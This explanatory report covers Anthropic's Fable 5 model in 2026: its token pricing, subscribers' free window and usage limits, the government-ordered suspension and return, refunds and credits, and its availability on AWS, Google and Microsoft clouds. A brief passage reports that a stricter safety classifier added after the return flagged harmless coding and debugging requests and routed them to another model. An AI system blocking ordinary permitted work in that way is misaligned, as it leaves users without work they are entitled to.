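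When every chip is busy, serving a Fable 5 token costs Anthropic the revenue it could have earned by using the chips for something else. Anthropic earns $25 from a million Opus 4.8 tokens. If Fable 5 needs twice the chip time per token, the same chips generate only half a million Fable 5 tokens in that time, which would bring in $12.50 at the Opus price and $25 at Fable 5's actual price. Under those conditions, selling Fable 5 at the Opus price would have halved Anthropic's revenue on every chip it moved to the new model, even though the serving cost itself was small. This is the best version of the compute explanation, and it fits a price of exactly double. But it depends on Fable 5 needing about twice the chip time, and Anthropic has not said whether it does.

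The third-quarter accounts support the idea of a shortage. Fable 5 came back on July 1, and over the next three months Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. That spending and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations with shares were the main reasons Anthropic returned to an operating loss. Extra capacity was evidently available but expensive, so an average serving cost of 15 cents on the dollar understates what Anthropic spent to serve additional customers that summer. The accounts do not show how much of the $5 billion went on Fable 5.

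The free window makes it less likely that Anthropic set the price high mainly to hold down demand, since a company with that aim probably wouldn't have given its newest model to every paying subscriber for two weeks. But usage limits capped how much each subscriber could use the model, and Anthropic may have wanted to measure demand before setting permanent terms.

### What customers would pay

Token prices mattered little to Anthropic's most demanding customers. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, and that this spending was less than 0.1% of those customers' total expenses in the third quarter. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that in one early test, the model finished in a day a job that would take a team of engineers two months. A customer who gets that result is unlikely to turn the model down because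 its tokens cost twice as much. Anthropic earned about 80% of its first-half revenue from businesses that pay by use, so a higher list price on its best model could bring in a lot of money.

Competitors' prices left room for an increase. According to Davies, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At Opus 4.8's price, Fable 5 would have cost the same as GPT-5.5 for input and less for output, even though it beat its rivals on nearly all the benchmarks Anthropic tested. OpenAI also sold a "pro" version of GPT-5.5 that cost more than Fable 5, so there was already a market for a top model at a much higher price.

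Mythos Preview's price is also hard to explain by cost. In April it was $25 and $125, five times the price of Opus. Nine weeks later Anthropic sold Mythos 5, which it expected to be at least as good, for $10 and $50. For the margin to stay the same, serving costs would have had to fall by 60% in those nine weeks. That is possible, since Mythos 5 could be a smaller model or run on better software. But Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to Glasswing partners and had promised to subsidise their use with credits, so it had little reason to match the price closely to its costs. A lower price made more sense once Anthropic was selling to everyone.

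Anthropic also charged exactly five times as much for output as for input on Haiku, Sonnet, Opus, Fable 5 and Mythos Preview. The ratio of actual costs should differ between models, because it depends on their design and on how customers use them. Anthropic seems to choose each model's price from a set of round numbers, and it probably considered what the model was worth to buyers as well as what it cost.

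The price of Mythos 5 counts against this explanation. Vetted security teams had no comparable product, since Fable 5 passed their most important requests to Opus 4.8, and some would surely have paid more than $50. Anthropic charged them the same as everyone else, as we would expect if it based the price on the cost of running the model, which is the same for both versions, though it may also have wanted to encourage defensive security work.

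Later price changes don't show why Fable 5 cost twice as much either. The cut to $8 and $40 in November could reflect lower serving costs, more chips or stronger competition. In the S-1 Anthropic warned investors that it might have to reduce its token prices, and it already offers lower rates to businesses that commit to minimum spending over several years.

Figures for each model's token volume, chip time and serving cost would show how much of the doubling in price was due to cost. Strauss and O'Reilly note that the S-1 contains no token volumes and no revenue or cost per token, even for the company as a whole. They want US regulators to require such figures from AI companies, just as the regulators already require oil producers to report their average price and production cost per barrel.

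## What did the free window include, and how much of it could subscribers use?

Anthropic initially offered subscribers two weeks of Fable 5 as part of their existing plans, without charging them its token prices. They got a little over three days, because Anthropic switched the model off on the evening of June 12 and it came back only after the free window had closed. During those days, subscribers could do less with Fable 5 than with other models because it used up their limits faster.

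### The offer of June 9

Anthropic announced that Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans would include Fable 5 through June 22, and that their users would need credits from June 23. It said it would extend the window "if capacity allows" and later restore the model to the plans "as quickly as we can", but it gave no date for restoring it, and subscribers couldn't know how much capacity it had or expected. Someone who bought a year of Pro for $200 on launch day could count on only two weeks of included access to Fable 5, and might have to pay API prices or go without the model for the other fifty weeks.

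Subscribers also had to select the model themselves. MCP Directory's *Fable 5 in Claude Code*, a guide written during the window, says that Fable 5 was not the default in Claude Code on any plan and that older versions did not list it, which confused some users on launch day. Organisations whose contracts forbade Anthropic to keep their data could not use Fable 5 because of the 30-day retention rule.

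### How quickly Fable 5 used up the limits

Fable 5 drew on the same five-hour and weekly limits as every other model. MCP Directory estimated that it used them up roughly twice as fast as Opus 4.8, and Claude Fast's *Claude Fable 5 Price*, a later guide, gives about the same figure. Anthropic has confirmed a faster rate but not a doubled one. Its November help article, *Claude Fable models on your plan*, says Fable models use up the limits "faster than other Claude models", and its launch post did not mention the difference. Double is a reasonable guess because the API price was exactly double, and MCP Directory seems to have reasoned from that price. But Anthropic can weight its models differently in subscriptions.

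Suppose a plan's weekly limit is 100 units and a job on Opus 4.8 uses one unit. If the guess is right, the same job uses two units on Fable 5.

| How a subscriber spends 100 units | Jobs on Fable 5 | Jobs on Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on Opus 4.8 | 0 | 100 |
| Half the units on each model | 25 | 50 |
| Everything on Fable 5 | 50 | 0 |
| Everything on Fable 5, with jobs that need twice the tokens | 25 | 0 |

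The last line is probably closest to the way many people used the model, because Anthropic had told customers to use it for their longest and hardest work. Using Fable 5 also left subscribers with less usage for the other models, so someone who tried it on Tuesday could run short of Opus on Friday.

Some users reported running out far sooner than a doubling would explain. MCP Directory quotes a Reddit user on the $100 Max plan who left two jobs running and found about half an hour later that they had used up the five-hour limit and about $100 in usage credits. Shopifreaks' *Here’s why Anthropic launched and shut down Claude Fable 5* (2026) repeats a report from the news site Decrypt that one test used up the daily allowance of a $100 Max plan in under nine minutes. (Anthropic has no daily limit, so this was presumably the five-hour one.) Shopifreaks also reports that Per Borgen, head of the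 coding school Scrimba, said he had used 1.3 million tokens in seven minutes.

These are anecdotes, and people whose limits lasted had less reason to post. The Reddit user ran both jobs at the highest effort settings, and MCP Directory blames those settings more than the model. Borgen's figure of 1.3 million tokens is hard to interpret without knowing what kind of tokens they were. At API prices, they would have cost $13 as fresh input but $1.30 as cache reads.

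The breakfast story shows that the free window could still cost a subscriber money. After the user reached the five-hour limit, Claude Code kept running and charged the user's credits at API prices. Switching to Opus would not have avoided the charges, because Opus and Fable 5 shared the limit.

In one Reddit discussion of whether Fable 5 lived up to expectations, the top commenter argued that people on paid plans couldn't use it enough to find out. MCP Directory read several such threads and found that most complaints were about the cost and the June 22 deadline, while people who had used the model for long jobs tended to praise it.

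Users soon found ways to make the limits last longer. Some had Fable 5 inspect a project and write a detailed plan for Opus to carry out later. Others had Fable 5 direct the work and hand most of it to the cheaper Sonnet. If limits followed API prices, a job that took two units on Fable 5 alone would take about 0.95 units with Fable 5 handling a quarter of the tokens and Sonnet the rest, so a subscriber could do about 105 such jobs a week instead of 50. One user who worked this way reported a much lower token bill and no visible loss of quality, though this is again one person's impression.

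Some subscribers also used Fable 5 less than they thought. When the safety classifiers flagged a request in Claude Code, the session switched to Opus 4.8 and stayed there until the user manually switched back. This could happen on the first message, because Claude Code also sends the project's notes and folder names, and those from a computer security project might trigger the classifiers even if the request was ordinary. Users who missed the notice could spend hours of the short free window on Opus 4.8, which they already had.

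### The suspension

The government's order of June 12 covered all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The government cited national security, and Anthropic understood the concern to be that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

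The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The company objected to the decision and called it a misunderstanding, but complied. Its other models kept working, so subscribers had roughly the same service as on June 8.

Accounts of the timing differ slightly. Anthropic says the directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Models News* cites a New York Times report that the administration contacted the company at about 1:15 pm and gave it roughly 90 minutes. Both could be true if a call came before the letter. FreeAcademy's *Claude Fable 5 Suspended* puts the shutdown at around 00:50 UTC on June 13 (8:50 pm Eastern on June 12).

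Nolan's report of the launch appeared at 1 pm Eastern time on June 9. If the model became available at about that hour, subscribers had it for roughly 80 of the 323 hours until the end of June 22, or about 25% of the promised time. The share is slightly higher in calendar days, at four of 14, although the first and last of those four were only partial.

Subscribers who waited to use Fable 5 lost the most. MCP Directory had advised readers to save the window for difficult, long-running problems and to have Fable 5 write plans and scripts that would still be useful after June 22. Anyone who spent the first few days preparing that work, or planned to start it at the weekend, never got to do it.

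Anthropic gave no date for the model's return. In mid-June, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, prediction markets put the chance of a return in the United States by July 1 at between 58% and 67%. The same site briefly reported that Fable 5 had come back for some users on June 18, then corrected itself to say that both models were still offline on June 22. Fable 5 was therefore unavailable on June 23, when subscribers were supposed to start paying for it. Claude Fast's timeline lists that date as the day use moved to credits, but the change had no practical effect while the model was offline.

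### The return on July 1

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day to Anthropic's own apps and API. Other companies' clouds were to follow. The model had been off since the evening of June 12, more than 18 days. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

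Anthropic gave subscribers one week, through July 7, instead of restarting the 14-day offer or adding back the ten days they had missed. It also capped Fable 5 at half of their weekly limit, which it had not done in June. The headline of TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* criticizes the shorter window, and the cap reduced free use even further. The calculation below uses the same 100 units a week and two units per job.

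| Period | Units a subscriber could spend on Fable 5 | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| June 9–22, as promised | 200 | 100 |
| June 9–12, using the weekly limit at an even pace | 48 | 24 |
| June 9–12, using a whole week's limit at once | 100 | 50 |
| July 1–7, with the 50% cap | 50 | 25 |

By July 7, a subscriber who worked at an even pace could have done 49 of the 100 jobs, and one who rushed in June could have done 75. A few whose weekly limit reset between June 9 and June 12 could have done more. Anthropic then extended the July offer twice, to July 19. At 50 units a week, the offer's 19 days allowed about 136 units, or 68 jobs, bringing the even-paced subscriber's total to 92 jobs. Subscribers could therefore use nearly as much of Fable 5 as Anthropic had first offered, but most of it came a month late and they had to spread it over more weeks.

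When Fable 5 returned, it was also slightly less useful to programmers, because Anthropic had added a stricter safety classifier as part of resolving the dispute. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Flagged requests went to Opus 4.8 instead.

### Refunds, credits and extra time

People who upgraded to Pro, Max or Team between June 9 and June 14 could get a prorated refund if they cancelled by June 20, according to a Forbes report relayed by Tech Jacks Solutions. Tech Jacks Solutions found no Anthropic page confirming the dates, but Happy Mag's *A Four-Day Fable* and 新智元's *Fable 5被禁，Anthropic开始退钱了* (2026), a Chinese report from June 14, give similar terms. According to the Chinese report, Anthropic emailed the offer to some users, while others had to ask customer support for it.

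Many subscribers who had paid $220, apparently for the top Max plan with tax, complained that they could get only half of it back. Under its general refund policy, Anthropic prorates refunds by how much the customer has used. Prorating by days would have returned about $183 to a subscriber who cancelled after five days of a 30-day month. Someone who bought the plan to try Fable 5 and used it heavily for three days would get much less under the usage-based policy. People who had subscribed through Apple had to ask Apple for a refund, because Anthropic cannot refund those payments.

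Taking the refund meant giving up the subscription, including Opus 4.8 and everything else in the plan. Subscribers who cancelled by June 20 and did not sign up again would also have missed the free use in July, which nobody knew about when they cancelled.

Existing subscribers apparently got no special refund. Anthropic offered no compensation in its suspension notice or in its announcement of the return, where it thanked users for bearing with the disruption. It could argue that subscribers had lost nothing they had paid for, since their fee was the same as before Fable 5 existed. That argument is weaker for those who kept a plan in June only because of the new model, but it is hard to see how Anthropic could have identified them. Tech Jacks Solutions pointed out that, for Enterprise customers, standard service guarantees rarely cover government-ordered shutdowns.

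Pro subscribers and holders of standard Team seats received a one-time credit in July. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion* ties the credit to the end of free use on July 19, when those plans lost Fable 5, rather than to the suspension. After the suspension, subscribers in general got only the extra time in July, which Anthropic did not describe as making up for June.

### Early access or a trial?

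Anthropic described the window as early access offered while the company was short of chips. It repeated this explanation in a July post that Enterprise DNA quotes, adding that it had extended access several times "as we secured additional capacity". PulseAugur's *Anthropic prices Claude Fable 5 at premium, limits sensitive queries* summarises a Forbes column by Janakiram MSV that similarly treats capacity as the scarce input.

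The offer also looked like a free trial. It let subscribers build Fable 5 into their work for two weeks, then charged them by the token on top of their subscription. MCP Directory told readers to treat the offer as a trial and decide before June 22 whether they could afford credits. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* later accused the company of pushing Pro users toward API prices.

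The chip shortage was real but only partly explains the terms. Anthropic set no end date on API access, where heavy use brought in more money, and rationed the model only for subscribers, whose heavy use brought in no extra money. A company short of chips has good reason to do that, so moving subscribers to metered billing was a way of dealing with the shortage, and Anthropic didn't necessarily have a separate plan to convert them.

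Events after the shortage eased are better evidence. If capacity were the only obstacle, Fable 5 should eventually have returned to every plan that had it in June, but Pro subscribers still needed credits in November. That month, according to Claude Fast, they got Fable models free for about a week when Fable 5.2 came out, then had to pay again. Anthropic did keep Fable 5 in the Max plans and premium seats from July 20, which counts against the idea that it wanted all subscribers on metered billing. This may not have been what it intended in June, since Willison thought competition from OpenAI had made the original plan untenable.

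For Pro, the view that the free window was a trial has held up better. Leaving the model out of that plan makes economic sense, because at Fable 5's launch price the $20 monthly fee would buy 400,000 output tokens and no input. The June window doesn't show how many subscribers would have paid, because Fable 5 was offline on the day they would have had to decide.

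## What happened to subscribers' access after the model returned?

Anthropic twice postponed the date when subscribers would start paying for Fable 5 by the token, and on July 20, 2026 it dropped that plan for its more expensive subscriptions. Subscribers with Max plans and premium seats could keep using the model for up to half of their weekly usage limit. Those with Pro plans and standard seats could use it only with usage credits, and Anthropic gave most of them $100 in credits to start. The same rules apply in December and also cover Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

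### From July 7 to July 12 to July 19

The included access that began on July 1 was to last a week. On the last day, Mehta (2026), in *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today*, reported that only people who paid per use would have Fable 5 from midnight Pacific time, and noted that this time Anthropic, not the government, had decided on the restriction. At 8:12 pm Pacific time that evening, less than four hours before the cutoff, Android Authority (2026) reported that Anthropic had extended the offer through July 12.

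The next extension came just as late, on Sunday, July 12, the day the offer was due to end. Anthropic moved the end date to July 19. Arkolith's *Anthropic Extends Claude Fable 5 Access Through July 19* reports that developers and heavy spenders had been discussing the deadline on X earlier that day, and some said they would cancel, ask for refunds or move their work to Cursor, Grok or other models. Arkolith cautions that these posts showed customers' concerns but not how many left.

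The last-minute extensions were better than none, but they made it hard for subscribers to plan their use of the model. Anyone who believed the July 7 date had good reason to use up their Fable 5 allowance by then, and Willison wrote that a lot of people were losing sleep trying to make the most of the model before their access ended.

Subscribers who rushed to use Fable 5 didn't necessarily get less out of the offer. Each account's weekly limit resets at its own fixed time, so the 19-day offer overlapped three or four weekly allowances. If the weekly limit were 100 units, with half available for Fable 5, a subscriber who used that full half of each allowance could have used 150 or 200 units on the model, compared with about 136 at an even pace.

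### Who was covered

Anthropic announced the July extension for "all paid plans", but on seat-based Enterprise plans it covered only premium seats. In June, every user on those plans had Fable 5 at no extra cost. Outlook Business' *Anthropic extended free promotional access to its Claude Fable 5 AI model* (2026) reports that users on standard seats could use the model under the extension only if their organisation had turned on usage credits. These users therefore lost their included access almost three weeks before Pro subscribers did.

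| Plan or seat | June offer | July 1–19 | From July 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | Included | Up to half the weekly limit | Usage credits |
| Max, both sizes | Included | Up to half | Up to half |
| Team, standard seat | Included | Up to half | Usage credits |
| Team, premium seat | Included | Up to half | Up to half |
| Seat-based Enterprise, standard | Included | Usage credits | Usage credits |
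| Seat-based Enterprise, premium | Included | Up to half | Up to half |
| Usage-based Enterprise and API | List price | List price | List price |

Anthropic announced the terms in the last column by July 18, at least a day before they took effect. Whether a plan included Fable 5 depended closely on its price. From July 20, the minimum price of a plan with Fable 5 was exactly five times what it had been in June. It rose from $20 to $100 a month for individuals, from $25 to $125 per member on Team plans with monthly billing, and, by Forrester's figures, from $40 to $200 on seat-based Enterprise plans.

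For individuals, this was closer to a minimum purchase than a price rise. The $100 Max plan includes five times the usage of Pro, so a dollar buys about as much use on either plan. But someone who wanted Fable 5 for an hour a week could no longer get it as part of a smaller plan.

### The $100 credit

Pro subscribers, whether they paid monthly or yearly, could claim $100 in usage credits. Team plans could claim $100 for each standard seat they had bought, up to $2,500 per organisation. The credits went into one balance for the whole team, and only an account owner could claim them. Standard Enterprise seats did not receive any credits.

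Anthropic gave the credit only to people who had a qualifying plan at the end of July 19, not counting free trials. Eligible subscribers could claim it from July 20 to August 2, and it expired on September 17 regardless of when they claimed it.

The credit worked on any model. The table shows what $100 bought at July prices, using the contract question and the large programming job described earlier.

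| What $100 bought | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens only | 2 million | 4 million |
| Fresh input only | 10 million | 20 million |
| Cache reads only | 100 million | 200 million |
| Questions about a 10,000-token contract | 500 | 1,000 |
| Large programming jobs, with five-minute caching | 1.7 | 3.4 |

The Decoder predicted that the $100 wouldn't last long. That was right for programmers, since a large job cost $58 and a second would have used up the credit before finishing. But someone with questions about contracts could have asked Fable 5 eight a day for the whole 60 days. The credit also went further in its last weeks, because Fable 5.1 arrived on September 1 with much cheaper cache reads. The same programming job then cost $44.50, so $100 paid for a little over two.

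Subscribers could easily spend the credit on other models by accident. Claiming it turned on usage credits for the account, which automatically pay for further usage of any model once a subscriber reaches a plan limit. A Pro user who was saving the $100 for Fable 5 could spend part of it by using Opus past that limit.

Claiming the credit also required a saved payment method. Anthropic charged nothing unless the subscriber later bought more credits, but people who had turned on automatic top-ups could use up the free $100 and start spending their own money without a separate notice. The credit was generous compared with a $20 monthly fee, and everyone who claimed it was already set up to pay for Fable 5 when it ran out.

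### How usage credits work

According to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, subscribers on individual plans turn on usage credits in their account settings, add a payment method, choose a monthly spending limit (or none) and buy credits in advance. They can also have Anthropic top up the balance automatically when it falls below a set level.

On Pro, every Fable request uses credits, even if the subscriber hasn't used any of the week's allowance. On Max, Fable requests use the allowance first. When the subscriber reaches the five-hour limit, the weekly limit or the Fable limit, the next request uses credits at API prices and a notice changes to "Now using credits." The subscriber can keep working until the balance runs out or they reach the monthly spending limit. A subscriber who has reached only the Fable limit can avoid the charge by switching to Opus or another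 model, as long as the plan has allowance left.

The switch is convenient for someone in the middle of a long job, but it can be expensive for someone who has left an agent running. A monthly spending limit is the main protection. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for Team and seat-based Enterprise plans* explains that the limit isn't exact because the system checks it before each request and counts the tokens afterwards. A Fable 5 request with 500,000 tokens of fresh input cost $5 before any output, so a single request could take a user several dollars past the limit.

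On Team plans, an owner buys the credits in advance and sets a limit for the organisation and, in some organisations, for each member. Seat-based Enterprise customers pay at the end of each month for what their staff have used. An Enterprise user who runs out can ask the administrators for more, and they may raise the limit or move the user to a premium seat.

Anthropic does not refund unused credits when a subscriber cancels, and spending them requires an active paid plan. Credits that individuals buy on or after December 7, 2026 will generally expire after 12 months, but those bought earlier don't expire. The 12-month rule already applies to Team and seat-based Enterprise plans.

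Anthropic's *Buy usage bundles* offers $50 of credits for $45, $250 for $200 and $1,000 for $700. With the largest bundle, output from Fable 5.2 costs $28 per million tokens instead of $40, close to the $25 that Opus 4.8 cost in June. But few people on a $20 plan are likely to pay $700 upfront.

### Half of one allowance

The 50% figure for Max plans and premium seats is easy to misread. Android Authority's *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (2026) described it as about half of the model's normal usage limits, as if Fable 5 had its own limits and Anthropic had halved them. Other subscribers apparently hoped it was an extra 50% on top of their plan, since Anthropic answers that question on its help page with a no.

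There is one weekly allowance, and every model draws on it. Fable models may use at most half. If the allowance is 100 units, the possibilities look like this:

| Already used on other models | Already used on Fable | Still available for Fable | Still available in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 30 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 70 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the fourth line, a subscriber who has spent 70 units on Opus and none on Fable that week can spend only 30 units on Fable, because only 30 remain in the plan. The 50 units allowed for Fable are not guaranteed, so a subscriber who wants to use them all has to keep them free.

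Anthropic's newer help pages confusingly mention "a separate weekly limit for Fable". The settings page tracks Fable use separately, but every unit used on Fable also counts toward the general limit. On plans with a five-hour limit, Fable use counts toward that too, so a subscriber may have to spread the 50 units over several sessions.

### The Claude Code bonus

Programmers using Claude Code also had reason to expect lower weekly limits from July 20. Anthropic had raised those limits by 50% on May 13, and its *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* gave July 19 as the end date, the same day subscribers' included access to Fable 5 was due to end. The Decoder reported the two changes together and described the result as sharply reduced limits.

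The arithmetic was correct. The bonus raised a normal limit of 100 units to 150, of which subscribers could use 75 on Fable 5. Without it, the overall limit would fall to 100 and the Fable 5 limit to 50, so both would shrink by a third even for subscribers who kept access to the model.

But the cut didn't happen that day, because Anthropic extended the bonus again. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* gives August 31 as the new end date. Notebookcheck's *Anthropic announces a 25% increase to Claude Code limits* counts four extensions over the summer and reports that Anthropic replaced the bonus with a permanent 25% increase on September 14. The company presented this as a raise, but X users attached a note to the announcement pointing out that weekly capacity would fall by 17%.

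| Period | Weekly limit in Claude Code | Most that Fable could use |
|---|---|---|
| July 1–19 | 150 | 75 |
| From July 20, as The Decoder expected | 100 | 50 |
| July 20 to September 13, in fact | 150 | 75 |
| From September 14 | 125 | 62.5 |

These figures are for a Max subscriber who worked only in Claude Code, and they are based on The Decoder's assumption that the Fable ceiling rose and fell with the limit. The summer bonus did not apply to the chat apps or to Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks, and it did not change the five-hour limits. Max subscribers who used Claude Code therefore lost nothing on July 20. Eight weeks later they lost a sixth of their weekly use, which still left them with 25% more than the normal limit of early May.

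### New capacity or a new competitor?

Anthropic said demand for Fable 5 had been higher than expected and hard to predict, so it had widened access in steps as it gained computing capacity, rather than letting everyone in at once and risking poor service. When it announced the July 20 terms, it also acknowledged that the process had frustrated users.

Willison gave the credit to OpenAI, whose new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, he considered clearly in the same class as Fable and Mythos. On July 12 he contrasted Anthropic's repeated deadlines with an announcement that morning by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux that the company was temporarily removing the five-hour limit on its Plus, Business and Pro plans. He thought OpenAI was winning users simply because nobody knew how long they would have Fable 5, and he urged Anthropic to keep the model on its subscriptions permanently.

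When it did so six days later, he argued that the original plan had become untenable because people would not pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without Anthropic's best model. The Decoder also thought competition was the likely reason. It said that GPT-5.6 Sol's performance was close to Fable 5's at a third of the cost, and that Chinese companies were pushing down prices for everything below the very best models.

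The timing supports Willison's explanation. On July 12 Anthropic was still telling subscribers that they would need credits after the 19th, but by the 18th it had decided otherwise. It could have been responding to a cheaper rival with looser limits. It probably wasn't responding to new hardware, because a company usually knows more than six days ahead when its chips will arrive.

One version of the capacity explanation avoids this objection. Anthropic had wanted to see how much subscribers would use Fable 5 before committing, but the suspension cut the June measurement short. By mid-July it had more than two weeks of data on how people used the model under a 50% cap. It may have found that it already had enough chips to continue access on some plans.

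Anthropic's accounts for the summer are consistent with both explanations. The $5 billion it spent on expensive short-term computing shows it was adding capacity. But a company pays such prices when it expects to lose more by turning customers away, and customers are more likely to leave when a rival sells something similar.

Neither explanation fully accounts for what happened to Pro. OpenAI's looser limits also applied to its Plus plan, so Anthropic risked losing cheap subscriptions as well as expensive ones. And if chips were the only problem, Anthropic could have given Pro subscribers a smaller share, such as a tenth of their weekly limit, instead of none. The most likely reason is that heavy use of Fable 5 could easily cost Anthropic more than the $20 fee, and losing some Pro subscribers would have hurt it less than losing people who paid five or ten times as much.

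Six weeks later the two companies moved together again, this time to tighten limits. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI brought back the five-hour limit on its Codex and Work tools days before Anthropic announced the end of the Claude Code bonus. The timing suggests the companies were responding to each other, though companies short of the same chips would also tend to loosen and tighten limits at similar times. Competition probably determined when Anthropic dropped its plan to remove the model, and limited capacity helps explain why it kept the cap.

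### The June promise

In June, Anthropic had said that it aimed to restore Fable 5 as a standard part of its subscriptions once it had enough capacity. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* relayed this aim, reporting that subscribers would probably need credits after a few weeks but that the model would ultimately join the subscription plans when capacity was available. Capacity was the only condition, so Pro subscribers had no reason to think they would be excluded.

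Anthropic made Fable 5 "a standard part" of Max plans and premium seats on July 20, only four weeks after the date on which all subscribers were originally due to lose included access. These users never had to rely on credits for all of their Fable 5 use, because the model was offline when the June window closed and was included in their plans again from the day it returned. However, their allowance was smaller than in June, when they could have spent their whole weekly limit on the model.

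Anthropic has not kept the promise for Pro plans and standard seats, though it never gave a date. In December, more than five months after the window closed, they still lack included access, even though Anthropic has since released two newer Fable models and lowered the price. Its help page now describes credits as the way Fable models work on those plans and does not mention a later return of included access.

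### The rules now

On October 30 Anthropic renamed its two Max plans. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026), Max 5x became Max and Max 20x became Ultra, and each plan kept its monthly price and weekly limits. Ultra accounts that Anthropic has verified no longer have a five-hour limit, but some newer accounts may still have one.

The weekly limits in the table use Pro as the measure, at 100 units.

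| Plan | Monthly price | Weekly limit | Most that Fable can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Small | None |
| Pro | $20 | 100 | None; credits only |
| Max | $100 | 500 | 250 |
| Ultra | $200 | 1,000 | 500 |

Ultra's weekly limit is ten times Pro's, although its old name included "20x". The renaming left weekly limits unchanged, so the "20x" apparently described only the five-hour limit, unless Anthropic had lowered the weekly limit earlier. The $200 plan now buys twice as much Fable use per week as the $100 plan, though the old names might lead someone to expect four times as much.

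Premium seats on Team and seat-based Enterprise plans follow the same 50% rule as Max, and standard seats need credits. Usage-based Enterprise customers and API customers pay API prices for everything. The cap covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 together, so switching between them does not give a subscriber a new allowance.

A Pro subscriber who wants Fable 5.2 can spend another $80 a month on either Max or credits. At $8 and $40 per million tokens, with cache reads at 20 cents, the large programming job that cost $58 in June costs about $36, so $80 in credits covers two such jobs a month. The break-even point is uncertain because Anthropic does not publish its subscription limits in tokens, but credits make sense for someone who needs Fable once or twice a month, and Max for someone who uses it every week.

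Max subscribers also get $100 a month in API credits and Ultra subscribers get $200, matching the price of their plans. These credits cover only requests that a subscriber's own programs send through the API, so they don't help someone who reaches the Fable limit in the Claude apps or Claude Code.

When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, it offered subscribers on eligible paid plans extra Fable use for a limited time. The help page indicates that the offers briefly brought the model to plans that normally need credits, which is consistent with Claude Fast's report that Pro subscribers got about a week free. Anthropic did not repeat the $100 credit. Outside those offers, Pro subscribers pay for Fable 5.2 from the first token.

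## Which clouds offered Fable 5, and on what conditions?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all began selling Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, at the same $10 and $50 per million tokens that Anthropic charged directly. Their offers differed in who ran the model, where it ran and who kept the customer's data. Anthropic required prompts and answers to be stored for 30 days on every cloud, a condition that many banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not accept. The model became unavailable on all three clouds on June 12. Amazon restored it by July 1, and Google and Microsoft followed soon after.

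### Why companies buy a model through their cloud provider

Most large companies already rent computers and storage from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. If they buy Claude there too, the cost goes on a bill they already pay, and they have no new supplier to approve. Microsoft (2026) argued in June that most corporate AI projects stall over purchasing, governance, networking and data rather than model quality. Microsoft sells help with all of those, so it has an interest in saying this, but the claim fits how slowly large companies take on suppliers.

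Spending commitments can matter more than convenience when a company chooses where to buy Fable 5. Many companies promise a cloud provider a minimum amount of business in return for a discount, and Claude counts toward that minimum for eligible Azure customers. If such a customer has committed to spend $10 million and expects to fall $500,000 short, it owes the money anyway. It could therefore buy $500,000 of Fable 5 through Azure at no extra cost, whereas buying the same tokens from Anthropic would cost it another $500,000.

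Staff can also sign in with their work accounts, and administrators can control who uses which model with their existing tools. Location also matters to companies that have promised customers or regulators to keep data in a certain country. The big clouds divide their data centres into regions, such as Northern Virginia or Stockholm, and normally let customers choose one, but the choice was much narrower for Fable 5.

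### Services the cloud runs and services it only bills

AWS offered Fable 5 through two services. One was Amazon Bedrock, where AWS runs models from many companies on its own machines. The other was Claude Platform on AWS, a service run by Anthropic that AWS (2026) described as the native Claude experience with AWS billing and authentication.

| Service | Who runs Fable 5 | Who sends the bill |
|---|---|---|
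| Claude API | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | AWS |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | Google; by November, also a version Anthropic manages | Google |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Microsoft |

According to AWS's technical page *Claude Fable 5*, even Bedrock charges appear on the AWS bill under Anthropic's name, because AWS sells the model through its marketplace for other companies' products. The bill therefore doesn't reliably show who runs the model.

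The difference matters most to a company's lawyers. Before Fable 5, Anthropic never saw customers' prompts to Claude on Bedrock. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), that guarantee got Bedrock through many companies' security and legal reviews. On Foundry, Anthropic has always processed the data. Gregor Beuster, an engineer whom InfoQ (2026) quotes, expected this to "ruffle some feathers in German enterprise", where OpenAI's models were much easier to get approved because Microsoft runs them itself.

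### Amazon

AWS launched Fable 5 on Bedrock in two regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm, and opened it to accounts gradually, depending on how much they already used Bedrock. Customers who wanted access sooner could contact AWS support. A company still waiting on June 12 could not use the model on Bedrock until July. Claude Platform on AWS was available more widely, in North America, South America, Europe and Asia Pacific.

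Bedrock may list a region but run the model in another. AWS can keep requests in a single region, spread them over a larger area such as the United States, or send them anywhere in the world. The table shows what AWS's technical page listed for Fable 5 as of November.

| Where the customer connects | Single region | United States routing | Worldwide routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
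| Three other US regions | No | Yes | Yes |
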